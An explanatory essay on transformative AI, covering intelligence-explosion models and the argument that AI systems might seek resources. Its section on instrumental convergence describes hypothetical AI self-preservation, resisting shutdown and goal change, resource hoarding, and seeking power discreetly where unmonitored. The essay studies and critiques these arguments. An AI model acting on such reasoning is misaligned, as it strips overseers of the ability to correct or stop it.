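# After transformative AI: intelligence explosion, resource acquisition and misuse by small groups

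## Transformative AI and what is predicted to follow it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The term covers any kind of machine that has this effect, while two related terms, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, are defined by abilities. AGI is AI that performs nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, defines it as AI that outperforms at least 90 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at almost all cognitive work. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the term nearly this meaning and explicitly includes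 scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Compute is the hardware that developers use to train, test and run AI.

An AI's effect on society does not depend only on how general its abilities are. If a company built AGI, the economy could still take decades to adopt it. AI that was good only at scientific research might transform society even while failing at half of ordinary office work.

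As of December 2026, nobody has built AGI in this sense. The strongest public models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. Methods for aligning models (making them pursue the goals their developers intend) remain imperfect.

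People who expect AI to match human experts disagree about what happens next. Some expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI and years of progress happen in months or less. Others think that once machines can build more machines with little human labour, output could grow faster than in any economy so far, and part of that growth could spread into space. Another worry is that a small group, from one person to a few hundred, might use AI to kill on a large scale or to seize control of a state. Some expect slow, uneven change, a view its defenders call "AI as normal technology".

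These views are partly compatible. An intelligence explosion could start an industrial one, since a vast supply of cheap cognitive labour would include the engineering work of designing robots and factories. It could also make it easier to seize power, because a company or government a few months ahead of its rivals might suddenly be years ahead. Terrorists could misuse a capable AI assistant without either explosion, so someone who expects slow change can still consistently worry about misuse. The main conflict is between slow change and the two explosions, but even these could partly coexist, because AI research could speed up for a while with hospitals and building sites hardly changing.

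### Where the idea came from

Irving John Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He defined such a machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would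 build one within the twentieth century.

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. That a machine can design a better one does not settle how much better, or how long the work takes. Suppose the first redesign brings a 10 per cent improvement, the next 5 per cent, and each later one half the gain of the one before. The machine would keep improving forever but never become more than about 21 per cent better than it was at the start. Good himself had been less sure a few years earlier. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely. He sketched a route that began with a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Many times the expense would produce one with that of a human baby, and a little more money would produce one with that of a baby Newton. People would then educate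 this machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. His error is evidence that dates are hard to forecast, but only weak evidence about whether the mechanism would work.

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traced the idea of an intelligence explosion back through a 1959 paper by Good, Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and John von Neumann's 1949 suggestion that automata above a certain level of complexity could build successors more capable than themselves.

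The modern dispute dates from late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the subject on a blog. Their posts were later republished as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson listed many points of agreement, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century. They disagreed about how likely it was that a single AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and believed Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought AI would be different because it could redesign the system that does its thinking, which humans have never been able to do with their brains.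 In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) later restated Good's thesis as a question about returns, asking whether an AI that uses its intelligence to improve itself gains enough from each round to sustain the next. Bostrom had described a "seed AI" whose every cycle of improvement is faster than the last in a 2009 piece for Edge. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide public.

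### A century of change in ten years

Much of the concern about transformative AI is about speed, and MacAskill and Moorhouse use a thought experiment to show why. They imagine that the scientific, technological and political ideas people produced between 1925 and 2025 had all arrived in the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific would come in late 1925, and people would first walk on the Moon in mid-1929. About 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Second World War would last some seven months, and thirty newly independent states would write their constitutions within a year.

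If events had moved ten times faster in 1962, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of thirteen days. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, would have had less than an hour to talk his captain, who wrongly believed that war had begun, out of launching a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, later wrote that if the group had had to decide within twenty-four hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

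One can object that a uniform speed-up changes nothing, because if thoughts and telegrams also ran ten times faster, nobody in the White House would notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this and offer a better version of the experiment, in which the century keeps its normal length but people are awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Technology then advances as it really did, while everyone has a tenth of the time to understand it, argue about it and pass laws. This version also avoids an oddity in the first, which has Soviet freighters crossing the Atlantic faster even though more productive chemists would not have sped up ships. Faster invention brings the next crisis before people have dealt with the last, even if each crisis lasts as long as it did before.

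Institutions make matters worse because many run on fixed schedules. In 2020, almost a month passed between the announcement of final-stage trial results for the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine and the US regulator's key meeting on authorising it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one cause may have been a rule requiring the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. A month's delay is tolerable when technology advances at its usual pace, but if it advanced ten times as fast, the same delay would be equivalent to ten months.

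MacAskill and Moorhouse go further and predict that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, with faster progress in mathematics and computer science and slower progress in fields such as drug development that depend on slow or expensive experiments. The thought experiment supports only the conditional claim that, if progress came at that pace, societies would face new weapons, new routes to dictatorship, a scramble for resources in space and the question of what they owe to digital minds, all within a few years. It is not evidence that progress will be that fast. How hard these challenges would be to manage depends heavily on whether AI also speeds up decisions. Good AI advisers would help, as MacAskill and Moorhouse say, but they expect human brains and institutional schedules to remain the bottleneck. That seems right for treaties and elections,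 but it is less obvious for a ministry or an army that has learned to act on its software's advice within minutes, which brings its own dangers.

### Exponential growth and faster growth

"Explosion" can mean several things, and the differences are easiest to see in numbers. A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every period, like savings at a fixed rate of interest, so the time it takes to double (its doubling time) stays constant. Growth is faster than exponential when the percentage keeps rising, so that each doubling tends to take less time than the one before. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives the example of a measure of AI capability that might grow by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after. The table extends this pattern to a year and compares it with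 steady growth of 10 per cent a month, with both starting from 100.

| After month | Steady 10% a month | Monthly rate rising by 10 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 132 |
| 3 | 133 | 172 |
| 6 | 177 | 577 |
| 9 | 236 | 3,352 |
| 12 | 314 | 30,974 |

After three months the gap is small enough for rough measurements to miss. After twelve it is a factor of about a hundred.

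Growth of the kind shown in the right-hand column need not reach infinity on a definite date, since every figure there stays finite however many rows one adds. As an example of a process that would reach infinity, Ord uses a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI researchers run on computers and make computers faster. When computing speed doubles, so does the speed of the researchers, who then need only half as long for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings are complete after four years. No one expects this to happen literally, because the time for each round of improvement would have to shrink towards zero, and some steps, such as training a new model or building a chip factory, will always take a while.

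The shape of the AI progress curve matters less for safety than one might think. Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would still produce a decade of AI progress every year, which is already the pace of the compressed century.

World output has grown at a steady rate in some periods and at an accelerating rate in others. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, an essay that draws on estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong, output took 1,000 years to double after the year 0, and later doublings took about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The acceleration then stopped. The doubling that ended in 1995 took 20 years, and growth has been slower since.

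Researchers disagree about how to interpret this record. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, found that a sum of four exponentials fitted a series going back two million years with an average error of 1.8 per cent. The best-fitting hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date, was off by 10 per cent on average and put that date in 2004. Hanson therefore describes an economy that grows at a steady rate for a very long time and then jumps to a much faster one, rather than one that follows a single accelerating curve and has recently faltered. He estimates doubling times of about 230,000 years for hunting, 860 for farming and 15 for industry, with a transitional phase before industry. In his preferred version of the model, another jump of similar proportions would reduce the doubling time to between one and three weeks. With so few past jumps,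 the pattern is a reason to take another one seriously but a poor guide to its date or size.

### Possible, likely, good or bad

We can ask of each scenario whether it is possible, how likely it is, and how good or bad it would be. People often answer one of these questions with evidence that bears on another. Good's argument, if it works, shows that an intelligence explosion is possible, but not how likely it is. Hanson and Yudkowsky could agree on much of the argument's background and still differ more than tenfold on the odds of a sudden takeover by a single AI. A physical limit on growth rates would be a reason to doubt that a scenario is possible, while a record of companies taking decades to adopt new machines is only a reason to think it less likely, and only if it depends on adoption.

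Whether these developments would be good or bad is a separate question. In a 1959 paper that Muehlhauser quotes, Good thought the explosion could lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. Yudkowsky, who thinks a very fast takeoff is quite plausible, says the outcome would depend on the AI's goals and is neither inevitably good nor necessarily bad. A century of progress in a decade could bring cures and great wealth as well as new weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse do not claim that it would be worse than progress at the usual pace. There is hardly any doubt that mass harm by a small group would be bad, so nearly all the argument is about how likely it is. Even a low probability can justify expensive precautions if the number of deaths would be large enough.

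## The case for an intelligence explosion

Good's argument left open how much each redesign would add and how long it would take. People who make the case today start from the size of the research workforce. The leading AI companies already have enough chips to run the equivalent of millions of researchers, if AI learns to do the work. Better software would let the same chips do more research, which would improve the software again. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) calls this outcome a software intelligence explosion because it needs no new chips. Software here means everything except hardware, including algorithms, training data, code and the tools around a finished model.

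### Millions of researchers on existing chips

The argument assumes that AI will eventually do AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think this may well happen before AI does most other work, because AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. AI companies also have unmatched data on how their own staff work, and automating that work would give them a large advantage over competitors. The paper's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that would run the automated research.

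The paper estimates the size of the workforce by dividing the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that AI models could produce in a day by the number a model uses in one working day. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which is one working day for a human researcher. This gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten in either direction, which makes the range 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of human researchers that the leading companies employ.

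The calculation assumes that an AI as good as an expert needs no more computing power to run than today's models, which could easily be wrong. It also counts computing power that now serves customers. But even if expert-level AI needed a hundred times as much computing power, the central estimate would still be 200,000 researchers.

A workforce thousands of times larger would not make progress thousands of times faster, since many of the new researchers would duplicate each other's work and all of them would need chips for experiments. Chan and colleagues argue that the gain could still be large, because AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because a company that lost nine-tenths of its staff would lose people who were doing valuable work, while one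 that gained a million researchers might run out of good uses for them.

Better chips have long helped engineers design better chips, but people still had to do much of the designing. If AI did all the research, every improvement in efficiency would enlarge the research workforce. At the current pace of improvement, Chan and colleagues expect this workforce to grow a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

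### The standard model

Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Most analyses start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In the AI version, A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much research work AI can do with a given amount of compute. The left-hand side is the speed at which A improves, L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant that reflects how productive researchers are.

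The exponent λ (lambda) reflects duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would improve the software twice as fast. At λ = 0.6 they improve it only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them try the same ideas or wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) reflects how ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a staff of constant size would raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. When β is above zero, the percentage shrinks as the software improves, because researchers have already found the easier improvements.

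So if the researchers are human, progress can keep its pace only if their number keeps growing. Industries from agriculture to semiconductors have had this experience, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Automation would change the situation because labour would then depend on the software. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the compute that runs the AI researchers, C, multiplied by the efficiency of their software, so L = CA. Substituting this into the first equation gives

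dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, the growth rate rises with A if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually write the condition for a rising growth rate as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort, or the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If doubling the effort more than doubles efficiency, it also more than doubles the workforce, so the next doubling takes less time. Ord uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β instead. Progress accelerates when r is above 1 on either definition, but with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the usual r is 1.5 and Ord's is 1.2.

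Suppose the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the first five doublings take 6, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0 and 3.4 months, so software becomes 32 times as efficient in just under two years. If β is 0.8, r is 0.75 and the doublings take 6, 6.9, 7.9, 9.1 and 10.4 months. The same gain takes almost three and a half years, and progress keeps slowing. AI does all the research in both cases, so full automation is not enough for an explosion, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. Measured values of r fall on both sides of 1, with wide margins of error.

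The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, and the gap between λ and β determines how quickly. Chan and colleagues give an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three fields of AI research. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months. Progress that would take a year at today's pace then takes about five weeks.

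That result depends heavily on λ. A λ of 1.4 means that doubling the workforce more than doubles the pace of progress, whereas duplicated effort would make the pace less than double. If λ is 0.6 and r stays the same, the tenfold increase takes about three years. Software also has to become about a million times as efficient, compared with a few hundred times in the original example, and it might reach its limits first.

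### More researchers or better ones

Ord observes that the standard model describes an explosion of efficiency or labour, since A measures how much work AI can do, not how clever it is. He considers the model something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

The same simplification can make an explosion look too easy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. That is hard to believe, and copies of a mediocre AI may likewise be unable to replace a brilliant one.

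Tadepalli's own model divides AI research into many tasks, of which AI can do a growing share. Technological progress raises both this share (capability) and the amount of work AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do (efficiency). An explosion then needs two things:

λη > β and λμ > (1−σ)β

Here η (eta) is the percentage by which a 1 per cent improvement in technology raises efficiency, and μ (mu) is the percentage by which it shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. The number σ (sigma) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. If η is 1, the first condition is the standard λ > β. The second is an additional requirement. The remaining human tasks limit overall progress if efficiency improves without capability, while the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks if only capability improves.

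In this model, AI never automates every task, but an explosion can still happen if the share left to humans shrinks fast enough. When Tadepalli fitted the model to recent AI progress and ran it many times with different plausible inputs, an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of runs. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 per cent of them. The model leaves out the chips that researchers need for training and experiments, and including them could lower the odds of an explosion.

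An acceleration could also be real but brief. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, which could produce what they call growth spurts. Suppose that training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need almost no compute, the total would only halve. Similarly, a component that already runs at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency can at most double its efficiency. Software efficiency might also accelerate without a similar acceleration in economic output, if AI became very good at optimising algorithms, where results are easy to check, but improved much less at other economically valuable work.

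### Software, chip design and chip production

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe two feedback loops besides the one in software. In the first, AI would design better chips by automating the research done at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. In the second, AI and robots would produce more chips by automating the physical work, from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories.

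The table gives their estimates for each loop. The last column shows how far each loop could raise effective compute, which is compute adjusted for the efficiency of the software that runs on it.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | A trillion times |
| Chip technology | Months to bring new technology into factories, then many months to print enough chips | 65% | A million times |
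| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 100,000 times with energy captured on Earth |

The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate because it depends least on new ideas. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and better designs would add to that growth. Software improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Davidson and colleagues call their numbers very rough, and they exclude regulation, conflict and other human obstacles from their probabilities.

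The loops would probably start in the order shown in the table and add to one another. The estimated chance of acceleration is 75 per cent with software and chip technology both automated, and 90 per cent with all three loops automated. So if the software loop were too weak, an intelligence explosion could still happen, but more slowly. In the paper's "gradual" scenario, AI progress continues at about its 2020–2024 pace until robots are building chip factories, then accelerates. In the "bumpy" scenario, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold, then its progress slows until the hardware loops take over. In the "rapid" scenario, a software explosion of at least a millionfold happens within months, and the resulting technology shortens the delays in the other two loops.

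Even the rapid scenario is slower than some earlier predictions. In 2014 Bostrom took seriously the possibility that AI could go from human level to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. Davidson and colleagues now think this very unlikely, because compute is limited and new models take months to train.

### How fast and how large

The most detailed attempt to quantify the software loop is Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper's simulation begins when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. The number of chips then stays constant. As software approaches a ceiling on its efficiency, r declines steadily to zero and progress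 stops.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last input, p, is the number of times the pace of progress doubles if the number of researchers suddenly doubles. With p at 0.3, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by 23 per cent. The gain is low partly because researchers duplicate each other's work and partly because they share a fixed number of chips for experiments, a limit that r also reflects. Each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before.

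Forethought ran its model many times with random values from these ranges. It estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that the explosion fits more than three years of AI progress into one year, about 20 per cent that it fits more than ten years into one, and about 40 per cent that it fits three or more years into four months. These are years of overall progress at recent rates, from chips and software together. It took three years to get from GPT-2, which wrote mostly incoherent text, to the first ChatGPT, and another three to get to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Fitting thirty years into one would require either a very large distance to the ceiling or a new kind of AI. The scenario AI 2027 is more aggressive, and in Forethought's model the chance of an explosion faster than that scenario's median forecast is only about 20 per cent.

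Much of the 60 per cent comes from the initial jump. The model assumes that software accounts for half of AI progress, so an eightfold speed-up in software that held steady for a year would deliver four years of overall progress. At the median values, acceleration adds little, because each doubling is at first only about 3 per cent shorter than the last, and r falls below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling. But compressing ten years of progress into one usually requires both a high r and a distant ceiling.

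The evidence for the initial jump comes from surveys and simple models. In an earlier study, five AI researchers' estimates of the total effect implied a tenfold speed-up in software progress. Their separate estimates for each source of the gain implied a 28-fold speed-up. A simple economic model gives 15-fold. Forethought chose a median of eightfold to be conservative, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements.

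The distance to the ceiling is much more of a guess. A human brain does roughly 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning, and the paper supposes that training the first fully automated researcher will take 10^28. Matching the brain would therefore make training about 10,000 times as efficient. The paper adds a further factor of between 10,000 and 10 billion for improvements on the brain, which has little data to learn from and is limited by biology. Historical gains are far smaller. The efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2 rose about a hundredfold in three years, and the paper notes that Epoch gives no examples of much larger gains over any period.

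Davidson and Houlden describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say that the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted". It extrapolates broad trends without representing how AI would make its discoveries, and it assumes that extra effective compute will keep improving capabilities as much as it has in the past. The model holds the number of chips fixed, which makes the forecast more cautious because companies would probably keep buying them. It also starts at full automation, and this makes the forecast less cautious because earlier AI will have used up some of the available gains. A variant that phases automation in gradually barely changes the chance of three years of AI progress in one year, but raises the chance of ten years of progress in one from 17 to 32 per cent. That variant also uses a higher r and a more distant ceiling, which probably explains the difference.

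### Generation time

In the standard equation, efficiency reaches infinity on a definite date whenever r stays above 1. In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, infinitely many doublings fit into about 46 months. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth of this kind. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the weaker condition in which progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or chips.

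In August 2026 Ord showed that the jump to infinity depends on treating improvement as continuous. Real AI systems improve in steps, because a company has to finish building an improved system before that system can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of each cycle the generation time.

As an extreme example, suppose that AI capability starts at 1 and that each generation takes three months and adds the square of the current level. The continuous version of this rule reaches infinity after three months, when capability in the stepwise version has only doubled. Stepwise capability then reaches 6 at six months, 42 at nine months, 1,806 at one year and more than three million at fifteen months. This growth is very fast, but capability remains finite at every date.

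Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the gains add up without limit and the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Solomonoff's toy model satisfies the second condition because each doubling takes half as long as the last. Generation times of a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on do not satisfy it, because their sum grows without limit. Even a constant gain per generation produces a singularity if generation times shrink fast enough, but no gain is large enough if they don't. So when generations are discrete, the default is growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity.

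Generation times almost certainly have a minimum. An AI can redesign the tools around a model in seconds, but these improvements soon run out unless the model itself changes. Better methods for the main phase of training take months to pay off, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. Ord therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would come in phases. Progress would accelerate while automation brought generation times down towards machine speed, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and eventually level off.

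This means that r > 1 does not imply that growth will reach infinity. Measurements of r over a limited range cannot show whether it will, because returns could change later or generation time could hit a floor. Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion.

It bears on how fast the explosion forecast by Davidson and Houlden could go, though it does not refute forecasts of that kind, since their model has a ceiling and never reaches infinity. At the median speed-up, their software initially doubles about every 11 days, while training a new AI model takes about three months. With only four new models a year, very large annual gains would have to come from big improvements between models, shorter training runs or upgrades to an existing model. Forethought tested a version in which some of the efficiency gains go into shortening training runs. The chance of three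 years of progress in one year was 57 per cent, compared with 56 per cent without the adjustment. The test assumes, however, that training time can halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. Ord expects training time to hit a limit, and if that limit is weeks rather than hours, the fastest outcomes in the forecast become much less likely.

Slower outcomes remain possible, and they could still be very disruptive. Rapid progress in other technologies may not require an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect their compressed century even if there is no software feedback loop, compute stops growing and efficiency improves more slowly than it does now. This would only require AI to become a meaningful substitute for human researchers.

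## The case for rapid resource acquisition on Earth and in space

An intelligence explosion would at first happen almost entirely inside data centres. Some people expect it to spread to mines, factories and eventually other planets. They believe powerful AI systems, or the people who control them, would seek far more energy and raw material than humanity uses today, and that machines able to build more machines could supply both quickly.

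### Why an AI might seek resources

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), an early version of the argument about motive, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still behave harmfully unless people designed them carefully. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, is a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so if chess is its only goal, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. It also has a reason to keep its goal unchanged, just as an agent that loves books would avoid becoming one that burns them. And it has a reason to acquire "space, time, free energy and matter", because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more of them. A robot needs only a goal and the ability to plan to have these reasons, not greed or a fear of death.

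Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, split the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not care about people. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that a few means are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. The means he lists are preserving oneself, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's thinking and technology, and acquiring resources.

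Even an agent with a modest goal might keep acquiring resources. Bostrom imagines one whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to keep checking that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the agent has no reason to stop if checking uses up nothing it cares about. An AI that cared only about its home planet could likewise build defences around it with material from elsewhere.

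Bostrom, however, limits the case for unlimited acquisition to a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and has technology good enough to expand using few resources. Without such technology, an agent may use more resources in expanding than it gains. If it has equally strong competitors, they may already have taken everything within reach.

### What the theorems show

Turner and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each of which gives a reward, and it discounts later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) per step. They define the power of a state s as

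Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total discounted reward that the best possible behaviour would earn from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent already has it. E is the average over many possible reward functions, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. A state therefore has high power if an agent in it could do well under many different reward functions.

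Turner and colleagues proved their main results by counting how many ways of assigning rewards favour each action. For example, suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or settle in any of three other states. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four outcomes in 24 ways, and the agent does better by staying on in 18 of them. The general result is roughly that if the futures one action opens up include a relabelled copy of the futures another opens up, at least as many assignments favour the first action as the second. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

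Developers do not choose goals by shuffling rewards, so it is unclear how far the counting applies to real systems. The philosopher David Thorstad makes this objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), using the example of his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. If he could also blackmail or murder her, far more ways of shuffling his values would favour a crime. But he would be hardly any more likely to commit one, because he did not get his values by shuffling.

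His other counterexample replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. It seems more plausible that the number of states an action leads to is a poor guide to what an intelligent agent will do than that adding harmless states solves the shutdown problem.

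Thorstad also separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help agents achieve their goals, that agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. An argument for the first claim does not establish the third. For example, money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too.

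In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow asked what an agent would do if its desires were random. He found that in a one-off decision, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. He did find a bias towards options that leave less to chance and, when one decision follows another, towards preserving the agent's desires and keeping more choices open. But he found no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. An agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, for example, would waste time by hoarding resources.

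The result for one-off decisions is weak evidence against Bostrom, since the point of having resources is to use them later. For sequences of decisions, the disagreement is narrower than the title of Gallow's paper suggests. Gallow is right that keeping choices open is not the same as gaining power, but wealth and energy usually widen an agent's choices. Whether they are worth acquiring depends on what the agent gives up to get them, which depends on its desires.

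Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the instrumental convergence thesis. He models agents that maximise expected utility and concludes that power is useful for most goals, but that one often cannot tell which of two options gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. Owning a laboratory and owning a port, for example, make different things possible, and neither set of possibilities contains the other. The thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. It therefore fits Bostrom's case of a superintelligence without rivals, but is a poor guide to the behaviour of weaker systems.

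These results leave open what training does to an AI's goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that an agent with one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown when given the choice in a new situation. The conclusion would be weaker if training reliably favoured the intended goal over the others. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo and colleagues (2022) warn that penalising power-seeking may not remove it, because a system could learn to seek power discreetly or where nobody is monitoring it closely.

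Thorstad is more optimistic about training. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence against the old picture of a machine that takes a one-line instruction literally, but much weaker evidence about how an AI would behave during months of difficult work in which it could actually take the forbidden shortcut. Instrumental convergence explains why a powerful agent with open-ended goals and little concern for people would probably take whatever resources it could, but it does not show that developers will build such an agent.

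### Why people would want the same resources

People want more energy and goods too, so rapid acquisition does not require disobedient AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a robot that costs $100,000 and does a job that pays $50,000 a year. It works almost around the clock, so they estimate that it does the work of five people and earns $250,000 a year. After $25,000 a year for electricity, repairs and other costs, it would pay for itself in less than six months. The return would fall as robots became common and their products became cheaper. Until then, every firm that could buy or build such robots would have a strong reason to do so.

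States have additional reasons to acquire resources quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if a single country waived its planning rules and grew as fast as it could, it would soon contain most of the world's industry. Other governments would then have to choose between relaxing their rules and falling behind economically and militarily. Authoritarian governments might grow faster than democracies, since they can force a higher rate of saving and ignore environmental objections. The pressure would be weaker if the leading countries agreed on limits and could check that the others complied.

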